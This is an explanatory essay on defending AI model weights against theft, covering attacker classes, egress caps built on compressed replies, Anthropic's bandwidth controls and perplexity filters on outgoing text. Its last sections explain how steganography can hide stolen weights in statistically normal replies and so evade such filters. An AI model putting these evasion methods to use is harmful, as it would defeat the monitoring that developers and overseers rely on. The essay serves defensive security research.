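# Protecting AI model weights in the data centre with physical security, one network exit and monitoring of what leaves

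## The argument and the terms it needs

The weights of an AI model are the numbers it learns in training. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, can have trillions of them, arranged in matrices, and they determine how the model responds to text. They are stored as a very large file. Anyone who has the file, suitable chips and a description of how the matrices fit together (the model's architecture) can run the model. Weight theft, called exfiltration in the technical literature, means moving a usable copy of that file out of the owner's control. It is a problem only for developers who keep their weights secret, because guarding one copy of a published file doesn't stop anyone from getting another.

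### Why a copy is valuable and where copies sit

Much of this subject's vocabulary comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the American non-profit research organisation RAND (2024). The report explains that weights are such an attractive target because a thief avoids paying for the computing power, data and years of research that go into training, and pays only to run the model. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a finished model was already cheap by comparison, at an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens, the units of text a model reads and writes, each about three quarters of an English word.

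Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, a talk on data centres and model weights, considers two consequences of theft much worse than the lost investment. A thief can remove the safety training the developer added before release, and the developer no longer has any say in who uses the model or for what. The owner also cannot get a leaked file back. RAND counts at least one irreversible leak, arguably two, of a model that was among the most capable of its time.

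Copies of the weights exist outside the servers that handle customer requests. RAND lists five settings that need protection: training, research on trained models, the developer's internal use, the service offered to the public, and installations that another organisation runs on its own premises. Thiergart said in May 2025 that researchers' laptops still sometimes held weights, though she expected that to decline. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues also mention development environments and backups as targets in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025).

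In October 2026 criminals attacked a cloud provider that hosted research machines for Fireworks AI, an AI infrastructure company with more than 10,000 customers. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) reports that the intruders used the provider to reach Fireworks' development machines and ran their own workload there. *警惕AI資安風險* (林, 2026) says the data they accessed included incomplete model weights belonging to some customers. Incomplete weights may be of little use to a thief, but the intruders came through development machines at a supplier, which a guard on the replies leaving a serving site would not have covered. RAND's first remedy, which is probably right, is to gather all copies of the weights onto a small number of monitored systems.

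### How a reply leaves the building

A user's message arrives at an inference server, a machine that holds the weights and produces the model's replies. The server processes the whole message in one pass, then generates the reply one token at a time. At each step it uses the weights and the text so far to calculate a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one using a pseudo-random number and adds it to the text. The pseudo-random numbers all derive from one starting number, the seed. The same model with the same seed should therefore give the same reply to the same message, although small differences in how hardware and software do the arithmetic sometimes change a token.

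The reply then crosses the data centre's internal network and goes out over its internet connection. The weights stay where they are, because the user needs only the text. A site designed around this fact would send all outgoing data through one controlled point, the network exit, which some authors call a choke point. *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, a February 2024 essay by Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety research group Redwood Research, places this point on a guarded link between two data centres within the operation. The inner one holds the weights and generates replies, and the outer one deals with users.

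The file is vastly larger than anything the service normally sends to one person. One trillion parameters (a parameter is a single learned number) at 8 bits each make 8 trillion bits. Eight bits are a byte, so the file is 1 trillion bytes, or 1 terabyte. Storing each number more coarsely or more finely changes the total in proportion:

| Parameters | 4 bits each | 8 bits each | 16 bits each |
|---|---|---|---|
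| 1 trillion | 0.5 TB | 1 TB | 2 TB |
| 3 trillion | 1.5 TB | 3 TB | 6 TB |
| 6 trillion | 3 TB | 6 TB | 12 TB |

The larger rows are realistic. A reader's comment on *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights*, a 2026 post by a researcher working on these defences, cites Elon Musk for figures of 3 trillion parameters for Grok-3 and Grok-4 and 6 trillion for Grok-5. At the two bytes per token that the post assumes, a thousand-token reply takes up 2 kilobytes, so 500 million such replies would equal a 1-terabyte file.

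### The argument in five steps

1. A copy of the weights can leave the data centre only physically, for example on a hard drive, or through the network connection.
2. Physical security closes the physical way out.
3. The copy must therefore pass the network exit.
4. The network exit is easier to secure than every machine inside the building.
5. Controls at the exit therefore protect the weights even after an attacker has broken into machines inside.

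*Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration* (Karvonen, 2024) opens with the first three steps. The fourth appears in a reply beneath the post, as "an underlying assumption". Greenblatt had already suggested the fifth, that a strict enough limit on uploads might prevent an attacker from getting the weights out even after totally compromising the inference servers.

The list of two exits is complete only if "physically" is read broadly enough to include side channels, which are paths that leak information by accident of design, such as radio emission from a cable. The timing of messages is also a side channel, but it runs through the network exit. The list covers only the copies in that building, and only ways of moving the file. An attacker can profit from a break-in, or even from a customer account, without moving the file. RAND counts model extraction and distillation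 as threats, in which an attacker reconstructs or imitates a model by collecting its replies, which the network exit is meant to let through. Greenblatt adds that an intruder could leave the weights in place and run the model there, unmonitored, which is probably much less bad than theft but could still do serious damage.

Closing the physical route means preventing anyone, whether an employee, a visiting technician or a burglar, from carrying out a storage device. Greenblatt's sketch of such a building includes a single entrance, thick concrete walls, a metal enclosure to block radio signals, searches of everyone who leaves, and staff who work in groups of five and watch one another. Karvonen's post assumes "perfect" physical security, while a clarifying reply beneath it requires only "good" physical security. The difference matters because perfect security would force a stolen copy of the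 weights to leave through the network, while good security only makes that route more likely. People disagree about how secure a real building can be.

Even then, the third step follows only if the site has one network exit. Engineers log in remotely to maintain the machines, and a developer may want links to offices, backup sites or other data centres. Each link is another exit unless its traffic goes through the same controls. Greenblatt expects the maintenance traffic to be tiny in total. That seems plausible for a site that only serves a model, but less so for one where researchers also work. The essay therefore proposes a separate, co-located data centre for researchers, with its own upload limits.

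The fourth step depends on the exit being simpler than the inference servers. An inference server runs a lot of complicated software, and an attacker needs only one usable flaw in it. A device that counts outgoing bytes can be built to do almost nothing else. Greenblatt suggests splitting the optical fibre so that several independent devices count the same traffic, with some built from unusual hardware in case the normal supply chain contains a back door. The advantage shrinks as the exit does more work, because a program that reads and judges outgoing text is also complicated software. It disappears if the attacker controls the exit too. RAND reports a heated debate about output limits among the security experts it interviewed. Some thought the limits extremely useful, while others thought them ineffective and harmful to legitimate customers.

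Finally, the controls at the exit have to keep any leak too slow for a thief to copy the weights while they are still worth stealing. A defender can set an egress cap, an enforced limit on how much data may leave in a given time, or use egress monitoring, which means checking the content or statistics of what leaves. Neither has to stop every leak, because a thief who got out a thousandth of the weights each month would need more than 80 years to copy them all, and the model would be obsolete by then. Keeping the leak slow enough is easier under partial compromise, when the attacker controls some of the machines inside but not all of them.

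### Who the attackers are

Whether these conditions hold depends on the attacker. After interviewing 32 experts, RAND sorted attackers into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, and defined a security level to match each one. RAND's follow-up report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), reprints the classes and uses the same security levels, but labels them WSL1 to WSL5 to distinguish weights from other secrets.

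| Level | What it should stop | Rough size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs (OC1) | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets (OC2) | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders (OC3) | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with fewer means but real access |
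| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-level hackers (OC4) | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, with state support |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states (OC5) | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion, with methods years ahead of public knowledge |

The definition of SL5 is more cautious than the others. A system at SL1 to SL4 can "likely" thwart most or all attempts in its class, while one could "plausibly" claim that an SL5 system thwarts most of them. RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible, and that nobody could protect a model connected to the internet against the most capable attackers. Thiergart, who co-leads an industry group working towards SL5, guessed in May 2025 that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with the most advanced perhaps starting on parts of SL4. Companies do not publish their levels,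 so this was an informed outsider's estimate. The estimated level is far below what is needed against the leading states, which can mount OC4 operations more than 100 times a year.

RAND also catalogued 38 attack vectors, or ways of getting at the weights, in nine categories. Many are ways of getting in, such as unpatched software, stolen passwords, compromised suppliers and bribed staff. The main appeal of the five-step argument is that, if it is sound, a defender can fail to stop any of these inside the building and still keep the weights. Some other vectors bypass the exit, including poorly guarded extra copies, stray signals from the equipment and physical access to the machines, which extends to armed break-in and military takeover. RAND warns that strength against one category does not make up for weakness against another, and it recommends defence in depth, in which several protections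 must fail before the weights are lost. Its benchmark for SL4 includes hardware-enforced limits on output rate, but only as one measure within a system of four independent security layers, and its benchmark for SL5 calls for eight layers.

### What favours each side

The defender's main advantage is the size of the weight file. Most secrets are much smaller. A dissident's emails or a company's source code would go unnoticed in an ordinary day's traffic, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that the research ideas behind a model can leak in a brief conversation. Nobody can memorise or dictate a terabyte of weights, so a thief has to move a great deal of data, which takes either a long time or a conspicuous amount of traffic.

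The defender also knows what the traffic ought to look like, because it has the program that writes the replies and can keep a record of the seed. A company guarding its email lacks this advantage, since it cannot predict what its employees will write. Rinberg and colleagues build on the fact that a reply follows from a well-defined process, so anyone who hides data in it must make the text differ from what the model would have produced. Hardware and software variations also cause some differences, and a patient attacker can try to hide data within them.

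The attacker still has one advantage, because a public service has to send out the text its customers pay for and so cannot close its network exit. Instead of opening a suspicious new connection, a thief can use hidden messages (steganography), which conceal data in ordinary-looking output. The available volume is large. Rinberg and colleagues write of hundreds of gigabytes a day moving in and out of a provider's data centres, and *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* estimates that OpenAI sends out about 1 terabyte of text a day. The second figure is probably too low even by its own method, because a footnote multiplies a trillion tokens by two bytes and gets 500 gigabytes instead of 2 terabytes. Correcting this raises the estimate to about 4 terabytes a day. The reader who supplied the Grok figures suggests that a data centre outputs 1 to 10 terabytes a day and that a model's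 size falls in the same range. If those numbers are roughly right, a thief who took over a large site's whole outgoing stream could have the weights in about a day.

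## First view: limit how much data can leave

The simplest control at the network exit is an egress cap, which limits how much data can leave. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) explains that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, an attacker cannot steal more than 10 gigabytes, whatever the method of attack. Most other defences depend on recognising theft. A virus scanner has to detect malicious software and a text monitor has to detect hidden messages, so an attacker with a good enough disguise can get past them. An egress cap only requires counting the bits that leave, so disguising the data doesn't get around it.

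Greenblatt's February 2024 essay develops this into a full design. The cap has to be low enough to stop a thief who controls every inference server from sending out the weights, but high enough for the service to run normally. This is possible only if everything the model sends its users while the weights are worth stealing adds up to less data than the weights themselves. Greenblatt thinks this could be true of a developer's best model, provided the developer compresses the replies heavily.

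### How much a model writes

Greenblatt expects a model to process at most 10 or 100 times as much text in service as in training, and perhaps less than in training, because a developer expecting much heavier use would probably do better to spend more on training a stronger model. Under the Chinchilla scaling laws, which DeepMind researchers published in 2022, the most efficient use of a training budget is about 20 tokens of text per parameter. A model with a trillion parameters would then be trained on about 20 trillion tokens and process up to 2,000 trillion in service.

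That range is too wide to show whether a cap would work. At two bytes per token, 20 trillion tokens take up 40 terabytes and 2,000 trillion take up 4,000 terabytes, while the weights take up 1 terabyte at 8 bits per weight. Most of those tokens are probably text that the model reads rather than writes, which helps, but a cap clearly needs compression too. Greenblatt calls the ratio of token data to weight size the main source of uncertainty and notes that the developers have figures that could narrow it.

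The argument also applies only to a developer's best model. Companies train cheaper models, such as GPT-3.5-turbo (Greenblatt's example), on far more text than the Chinchilla ratio recommends, because a small model trained on a lot of text is cheap to run for millions of people. These models produce much more output relative to their size, so a cap on outgoing data either protects them less well or restricts their use more.

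### From message to reply

Greenblatt's two data centres, the inner one with the weights and the outer one facing the users, handle a message in four steps:

1. The outer data centre receives a user's message, gives it an ID number and passes both inward. If the reply will involve random choices, it sends a seed as well.
2. The inner data centre generates the reply.
3. The inner data centre compresses the reply against a weaker model and sends out only the compressed bits and the ID.
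4. The outer data centre, which has its own copy of the weaker model, decompresses the reply and sends it to the user.

The cap applies to the outgoing link in step 3. The text is compressed with arithmetic coding, which uses fewer bits for tokens the weaker model considers more likely. A token to which the weaker model gave probability *p* takes about −log₂ *p* bits, so a token with a probability of 50% takes 1 bit, one with 99% takes about 0.014 bits, and one with 0.1% takes about 10 bits. The sender and receiver both run the weaker model over the text so far and get the same probabilities, so the receiver can work out which token the bits stand for.

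If the stronger model draws its tokens from a distribution *P* and the weaker model predicts a distribution *Q*, the link must carry an average of H(*P*) + KL(*P*‖*Q*) bits per token. The entropy, H(*P*), measures how random the stronger model's choices are. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(*P*‖*Q*), measures how far the weaker model's predictions are from the stronger model's. The seed could reduce the entropy part, because the link need not carry random choices that both sides can reproduce. Greenblatt suspects that the average might then equal the divergence alone, but leaves the exact coding scheme open.

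The developer can reduce the divergence by training the weaker model to imitate the stronger one, and by training the stronger one to write short replies in words the weaker one would predict, as long as quality holds up. Greenblatt is "radically uncertain" but thinks 100-fold compression is plausible with all these measures, which would bring the average to about 0.1 bits per token.

The weaker model sits outside the guarded link, so the developer has to be willing to lose it. It could be an openly published model or an old one. The essay suggests using GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 as the helper when guarding GPT-5. A more capable helper would compress better, but losing it would be worse.

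Users like to see a reply appear as the model writes it, but sending each 0.1-bit token separately would use far more data for addressing than for the tokens, because an ordinary internet packet carries at least 40 bytes (320 bits) of addressing. Greenblatt proposes bundling ten tokens from each of 128 users into one message, with about 128 bits of content and a label of 8 or 16 bits. This would require writing a network protocol from scratch.

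Much of the text never needs to cross the link. The outer data centre already has the prompts. When the model writes several candidate replies and picks the best, the rejected ones can stay inside, as can its private reasoning and the intermediate steps of an agent working through a long task. Keeping reasoning inside reduces outgoing data by more than it did in 2024, because newer models often reason at length before they answer. The inner data centre still has to store this material for later inspection and because an agent may need to refer back to it.

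### Eight billion books

Greenblatt tests the idea on GPT-6, which was then hypothetical. The calculation takes GPT-4's weights to be 10¹² bytes, or 1 terabyte, after compression. It assumes that each new generation uses 100 times more computing power, which under the Chinchilla laws means ten times more parameters. GPT-6 would then take up 10¹⁴ bytes, or 100 terabytes. Now suppose it writes a short book of 100,000 tokens for every person on Earth:

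- 8 × 10⁹ people × 10⁵ tokens = 8 × 10¹⁴ tokens
- 8 × 10¹⁴ tokens × 0.1 bits = 8 × 10¹³ bits = 10¹³ bytes

The compressed books are a tenth the size of the weights. A thief who used the entire outgoing stream to send weights would have only a tenth of the model when the legitimate allowance ran out.

The number of books was arbitrary, but Greenblatt later checked the total against real usage. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said the company generated about 100 billion words a day. If GPT-4 wrote a tenth of that, it produced about 2 trillion tokens in six months, and tenfold growth per generation would bring GPT-6 to 2 × 10¹⁴ tokens, a quarter of the books' total.

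The assumed size of the model is more generous. Grok-5, at its reported 6 trillion parameters, would take up 12 terabytes at 16 bits each, slightly more than the 10 terabytes of compressed books. At 8 bits each, it would take up 6 terabytes, less than the books. Greenblatt acknowledges that better algorithms could make GPT-6 much smaller than the calculation assumes, and that developers may need to protect smaller models. The result also depends directly on the figure of 0.1 bits per token, which was only a hope in 2024.

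### How far replies compress

Fabien Roger ran a first test, which Greenblatt includes as an appendix. Roger used two models from Pythia, a family of open research models. He trained the larger one on answers from Alpaca, a public collection of instructions and responses, then trained the smaller one to imitate the larger one's output. He then measured how well the smaller model predicted new answers from the larger one. With these predictions, the answers could be encoded in less than 1 bit per token, and the figure fell further as both models grew with the gap between them held fixed. Even so, 0.1 bits looked unlikely without further measures, such as training the larger model to be predictable. The larger model always picked its most probable token, so the figure excludes the bits needed to record random choices. An ordinary service would have to send those bits or use a shared seed to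 make them unnecessary.

Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, from Harvard, Cambridge and Anthropic, published much fuller measurements in 2026. They report compression ratios, which are compressed size divided by original size, counting each uncompressed token as roughly 15 to 17 bits depending on the vocabulary.

The lossless method, which reproduces every word, uses Mistral-7B, a small open model, with ten interchangeable adapters. These are small sets of extra weights, each trained on one kind of conversation. On a large public collection of chatbot conversations, the plain model reached a compression ratio of 0.18, and the right adapter halved that to 0.09, or about 1.4 bits per token. Gzip, a standard compression program, reached only 0.77 on the same scale. Role-play compressed best, at 0.05, while general chat reached 0.11. When a program chose the adapter from the user's prompt alone,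 the average was still 0.10.

This is the most useful result for a defender, because it lowers the cap about elevenfold without changing anything the customer sees. A thousand-token reply shrinks from 2 kilobytes to roughly 170 bytes, so it would take nearly 6 billion such replies to equal a 1-terabyte file, compared with 500 million uncompressed. Replies may compress even further, since nobody had trained the models that wrote these conversations to be predictable to Mistral-7B.

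Their second method has the model write a full solution and then rewrite it as briefly as it can, before arithmetic coding compresses the result. On 90 competition mathematics problems this gave a compression ratio of 0.039, or 0.034 when the researchers kept the most compressible of ten rewrites. Both ratios amount to a little over half a bit per token of the original. The rewrites are about a quarter as long and contain less padding, so they are harder to compress per character, but the total compressed size still halves. A terse solution may suit someone who only wants the answer, but it is worse for a student who needs the explanation. Rinberg and colleagues also warn that users may not realise they are getting a substitute.

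The third method produces the ten bits in the paper's title. A small model, Claude Haiku, attempts a problem and writes ten yes-or-no questions about its own solution. A large model, Claude Opus, answers them, and Haiku revises its work. Only the ten answers have to leave the inner data centre, because the inner side can run its own copy of Haiku to work out the questions. Opus's full replies to these problems averaged between 164 and 1,083 tokens, so ten bits is 0.01 to 0.06 bits per token, well below Greenblatt's target.

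However, those ten bits do not carry the whole of Opus's reply. Of the problems that Opus could solve and Haiku could not, the exchange let Haiku solve 23% to 72% on the easier benchmarks and 7% to 38% on the harder ones. Much of that gain came from Haiku thinking again. When Haiku answered its own questions, it solved 19% of those problems in school mathematics, compared with 23% when Opus answered, and 36% in programming, compared with 38%. In competition mathematics it did better alone, solving 11% compared with 7%.

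Opus also had the correct answer, which no real service could supply. In a variant where Opus relied on its own solution and a judge could end the exchange early, the average rescue rate across all the problems that were difficult for Haiku fell from 27% to 22%. The researchers made both changes at once, so it is unclear how much each contributed. They did not test the method on open-ended writing or advice, which has no single correct answer.

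Applied to the eight billion books, the measured rates give totals quite different from the optimistic one:

| Method | Bits per original token | Total for 8 × 10¹⁴ tokens | Compared with 100 TB of weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| No compression | 16 | 1,600 TB | 16 times |
| Lossless, Rinberg and colleagues | about 1.4 | about 140 TB | 1.4 times |
| Roger's test | just under 1 | just under 100 TB | about equal |
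| Brief rewrites, Rinberg and colleagues | a little over 0.5 | 50 to 60 TB | just over half |
| Greenblatt's optimistic case | 0.1 | 10 TB | one tenth |

The table is only a rough guide, since a rate measured on mathematics solutions may not hold for books. It suggests that compression can shrink a service's output to about the size of a very large model, but not yet far below it. Thieves can also compress the weights they steal. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) reports compression of 16 to 100 times, which could cancel the defender's gain.

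Rinberg and colleagues suggest setting tighter caps for more dangerous models. The most capable model would send out only yes-or-no answers, which a smaller model on the other side of the exit would use to write the replies. Less capable models would have looser caps. They note that this gains little if every model above a certain size is extremely dangerous. It seems a reasonable way to get some use out of a model that its developer would otherwise keep entirely offline, but customers would get the smaller model's writing, with only limited guidance from the larger one.

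All these schemes share a weakness that the 2024 essay does not address. The sender and the receiver must calculate exactly the same probabilities, but small numerical differences between machines can prevent this. One mismatch can make a token decode wrongly, and the receiver then predicts every later token from the wrong text. Earlier studies often missed the problem because they compressed and decompressed on a single machine. Rinberg and colleagues discuss several remedies, including using identical hardware and software on both sides, adding extra bits that realign the two calculations, and restarting the code at intervals so that an error spoils only one block. They still regard the general problem as open. However, a developer who owns both data centres can choose matching machines, so this looks more like an added burden than a reason to reject the schemes.

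### Building the cap into the cable

If software on an ordinary server enforces the cap, an attacker who takes over that server can switch the cap off. Greenblatt therefore wants the outgoing cable to be physically incapable of high speed, so that copying the weights would take a long time even if every other restriction failed. If GPT-6 wrote its eight billion books over one year, the compressed stream would average about 2.5 megabits per second, a rate that many home connections can upload. At that speed, the 100 terabytes of weights would take ten years to leave.

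A slow cable isn't enough by itself, because demand varies through the day and a cable fast enough for the busiest hour has spare capacity at night that a thief could use. The independent meters on the split fibre therefore keep a running total of outgoing data, and an attacker has to corrupt all of them to hide that the total has exceeded the limit. The meters don't need an internet connection, because each can have its own display for staff to read. Since a splitter gives each meter only a copy of the signal, a person or another device has to cut the link when the total exceeds the limit. The essay does not settle what happens to customers at that point, and a company would be under pressure to raise the limit instead of cutting the link.

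Incoming traffic needs no such cap. Greenblatt suggested making some cables physically one-way, so that prompts and software updates can enter without opening another way out, but did not know how easy this would be. Such devices, called data diodes, already exist, and *Implementing Data Diodes Using Commodity Hardware and Open Source Software* (2026) is about making them from ordinary parts. In Rinberg and colleagues' scheme, if the inner data centre cannot reliably reproduce Haiku's questions, Haiku can send them in through a diode while the outgoing answers stay at ten bits.

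Counting the bits that leave misses side channels. An attacker could signal by delaying some messages and not others, which adds nothing to the count. Greenblatt thinks a developer can keep such leaks negligible, but perhaps only if the computers that operate the cable remain uncompromised, which is a stronger condition than having one trustworthy meter. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) estimates that a guarded link will always leak a little through the timing and order of messages or through faked failures, but too slowly to carry large amounts of data. A slow leak could still carry a password or a short research result, but a cap on bulk data would not stop those either.

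The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) also relies on hardware. It uses a physical limit on outgoing data as a backstop in case detection fails, provided the model is much larger than the outputs it has to send.

### If the cap has to be looser

If the service needs to send out several times as much data as the weights contain, the limit no longer guarantees that the weights can't be stolen. Greenblatt argues that theft would still be hard, because an attacker could use only part of the flow. Generating huge numbers of fake requests over a long period would be conspicuous. Hiding data in replies to real customers would get less data out per reply, and customers might notice the drop in quality. The developer could also paraphrase replies on the way out to damage any hidden data, provided the attacker did not control the paraphrasing program.

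The developer could also shuffle the weights regularly. A model gives the same output if its neurons and attention heads (its internal processing units) change places, as long as their connections move with them. But pieces copied before a shuffle will not fit pieces copied after it, so a thief would have to restore a standard order each time or use much more bandwidth.

An attacker might instead try to train a smaller copy of the model inside the data centre and steal that. Greenblatt thinks this would occupy so many processors for so long that it would be hard to hide, and that it might be no easier than training a model elsewhere.

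These are sensible obstacles, but most of them work only if somebody notices something wrong. A strict cap was appealing because it didn't depend on anyone noticing.

Greenblatt estimated about a 25% chance that the proposal could cheaply force attackers to break physical security, and about a 60% chance that compressing replies and restricting uploads would be a useful line of defence, even without a strong guarantee. These estimates were informal and date from early 2024. Greenblatt disclaimed security expertise, had spent 30 to 50 hours thinking about and discussing the subject, and had not had experts review the essay. Later compression results give little reason to raise the 25% estimate, since the best lossless rate is still about 14 times the optimistic target. The 60% estimate is better supported, because at least one leading developer now uses a form of the idea.

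### Anthropic's controls

Anthropic announced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under a stricter set of protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). Of the more than 100 security measures in place, most of the others the company highlighted, such as requiring a second person to approve access to the weights, were established practice elsewhere. Anthropic's full report, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), describes the bandwidth controls as more unusual and experimental.

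The controls cover the environments that hold weights, and security systems can block traffic when unusual bandwidth use suggests a theft. Anthropic expects the limits to become low enough over time that stealing the weights before anyone detects it would be very difficult, even for an attacker who had otherwise significantly compromised its systems. This is a more modest goal than Greenblatt's. If the weights took up 3 terabytes and staff needed two days to notice and stop a theft, a limit below 1.5 terabytes a day would be enough. With this looser limit, however, the defence again depends on detection.

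Anthropic says the work of setting limits also improved its ability to detect and respond to attacks, because staff had to find out how data was leaving its internal systems. That is a good reason to start with a loose cap rather than wait for a perfect one.

ASL-3 is meant to stop criminals, corporate spies, terrorist groups and insiders without real access to the weights. It does not cover states that target the company specifically, or insiders who have access or can request it. This is roughly SL3 on RAND's scale. A cap on outgoing data is attractive mainly as a defence against attackers who have already got past every other defence, but Anthropic did not claim protection against the attackers most likely to do that.

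Anthropic's later disclosures add little about the controls. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic listed the controls first among ten notable measures and wrote that they make the theft of "multi-terabyte model weights more time-consuming and detectable". It repeated those words in its April report on Claude Mythos Preview. The controls were still on the list in August, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's summary of the company's next risk report. The public version of that report had caveats on six of the ten measures blacked out and did not show which six.

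None of these accounts includes a rate, so outsiders cannot calculate how long a theft would take or tell whether the limit is strict or nominal. Keeping the exact limit secret is understandable, because a thief who knew it could stay just below it.

It is also unclear whether egress limits cover every copy of the weights, and a limit at one site does not protect a copy at another. Anthropic offers its main models through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services as well as directly. In 2025 it required partners that host its models to match its security controls. The nine examples it named included audit logs and approval for access but not egress limits, although the list was not exhaustive.

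Rinberg and colleagues cite Anthropic's use of egress limiting alongside the proposals from RAND and Greenblatt. Two of the paper's authors work at Anthropic, so this example is weak evidence of what OpenAI, Google or other developers do. Any of them could run a similar cap without announcing it.

Anthropic described egress limits in 2025 as a step towards keeping weights on air-gapped networks, which have no connection to the outside. According to its published roadmap, the company was sceptical in May 2026 that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. By October its engineers had built prototype environments and run workloads in them to measure the lost productivity, though they had not put the same effort into physical security controls. Anthropic now plans to deploy inference systems in isolated environments "in the near future", and has added physical security at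 its own data centres to its goals for July 2027.

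## Second view: check whether outgoing text looks normal

An egress cap limits how much data leaves, regardless of its content. In 2024 Karvonen proposed checking the content as well. A language model much smaller than the guarded one would score how predictable everything leaving the inference servers is. Ordinary replies should be fairly predictable to another language model, while weights written out as text should not be. The filter would block or flag anything too unpredictable.

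Scoring takes little compute because the small model only has to read the text, not write any. Rinberg and colleagues say that even for a single model, throughput is typically 3 to 10 times higher for reading than for writing. The check can also run after a reply has gone out, so users don't wait for it, but then it can only raise an alarm. In either case, the filter needs the text before the site encrypts it to send to the user, because encrypted text looks random.

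### Measuring surprise

The score is perplexity. For a text of *N* tokens, it is

perplexity = exp( −(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*(*xᵢ* | *x₁* … *xᵢ₋₁*) )

where *p* is the probability that the small model gives to each token after reading the ones before it. The same number is 2 raised to the average bits per token that arithmetic coding would need. A perplexity of 4 therefore means 2 bits per token, as if the model had to guess among four equally likely tokens at every step.

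Here are two five-token texts, with invented probabilities:

| Text | Probability of each token | Total bits | Bits per token | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thank you for your help | 1/16, 1/2, 1/4, 1/2, 1/4 | 10 | 2 | 4 |
| 730 291 584 467 018 | 1/1,000 each | about 50 | about 10 | 1,000 |

The small model cannot predict the next group of digits, so its loss is about 10 bits per group. If a thief turned the weights into random tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, the text would look even less normal, with a perplexity of at least 100,000 on average.

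The perplexity of real traffic varies with the kind of text. In compression experiments by Rinberg and colleagues, the plain Mistral-7B model compressed role-play to 11% of its original size but code and technical chat only to 28%. Those ratios correspond to perplexities of about 3 and 18. A single threshold must therefore be well above 18 to avoid flagging a lot of legitimate programming help. Some legitimate replies, such as a list of random passwords, will exceed almost any threshold.

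A better-trained filter would narrow the range. With the right topic adapter, the perplexities for the same two categories fell to about 1.7 and 2.8. A developer could train its filter on its own ordinary traffic and set a much lower threshold for each kind of conversation.

### How many false alarms the filter can afford

Karvonen assumes GPT-4's weights total 2 terabytes. If the site let 1 gigabyte a day leave unchecked, a thief using all of it would need 2,000 days, or about five and a half years, to steal the weights. If the filter wrongly flagged 100 megabytes of legitimate text a day and the site let it through anyway, a thief hiding the weights in that text would need 20,000 days, or about 55 years.

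A flagged reply of 2 kilobytes could carry at most a billionth of the model's weights, so staff do not need to investigate these alarms individually. Most other security alarms need a quick investigation because missing one could mean missing the whole theft. A hundred megabytes of flagged text a day would be about 50,000 replies of a thousand tokens each, too many for staff to read. They can instead act when the daily total rises, or when one machine produces far more than its share.

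Karvonen concludes that the filter could have a very high false-positive rate, but this depends on how much text the site sends. At 1 terabyte a day, 100 megabytes is only one reply in 10,000. A filter that wrongly flagged 1% of replies would flag 10 gigabytes a day, enough to carry 2 terabytes in 200 days. Compressing the weights would also shorten the theft. The 16- to 100-fold compression that Brown and colleagues report would cut 2,000 days to between 20 and 125, and 20,000 days to between 200 and 1,250. The defender can avoid the loss by blocking flagged replies, but this means refusing or rewriting some honest ones.

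Both of Karvonen's sums cover only data that the filter flags or never checks. They leave out weights hidden in text that passes.

### Why normal text has room for a hidden message

A commenter on the post objected that hiding data in natural-looking text is "quite easy", because an attacker can use the text's remaining entropy. Suppose the model gives "big" and "large" a probability of one half each. A normal server chooses between them with a pseudo-random number, but a compromised server could use the next bit of a stolen file instead. If the attacker has encrypted the file, its bits look random too, so both words appear as often as before and the perplexity doesn't change.

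Entropy also sets the limit on this method. If a model has eight equally likely replies to a question, its choice can carry 3 bits, because someone who sees only the reply can distinguish at most eight cases. The choice carries nothing if only one reply is possible. Rinberg and colleagues prove the general limit from Claude Shannon's 1948 source coding theorem, by which no code can represent data in fewer bits, on average, than its entropy. A scheme that reliably put more information into a text than the text's entropy would break that rule, since compressing the text would also compress the message below its entropy.

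Rinberg and colleagues also restate a 2002 result by the cryptographers Hopper, Langford and von Ahn on the limits of filters. If standard cryptographic tools exist, then for any filter that runs in a reasonable time and judges only the text, some scheme for hiding data will set off the filter almost no more often than honest text does, while carrying nearly as much data as the text has room for. Room here means min-entropy, a stricter measure based on the single most likely text. The theorem allows the scheme to be very slow, so it does not alone rule out filters that work in practice.

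Recent work has removed much of that hope. *Efficient Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography via Range Coding* (2026) reports hiding 5.93 bits per token in text from GPT-2, a small older model, which equalled the text's entropy per token. The method left the model's probabilities unchanged and hid up to about 1,555 bits per second. *Provably Secure Steganography Based on List Decoding* (2026) reports that trained detectors do about as well as guessing against provably secure schemes like this one, scoring close to 50% on F1, a combined measure of missed and false detections.

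Chatbot replies have less room for hidden data than GPT-2's text. The best lossless compression in the previous section needed about 1.4 bits per token, so their average entropy can't be higher than that. A terabyte of such replies could therefore hide at most about 90 gigabytes if the thief kept the text statistically normal. A thief who controlled the whole stream could still remove a 1-terabyte model in 11 days.

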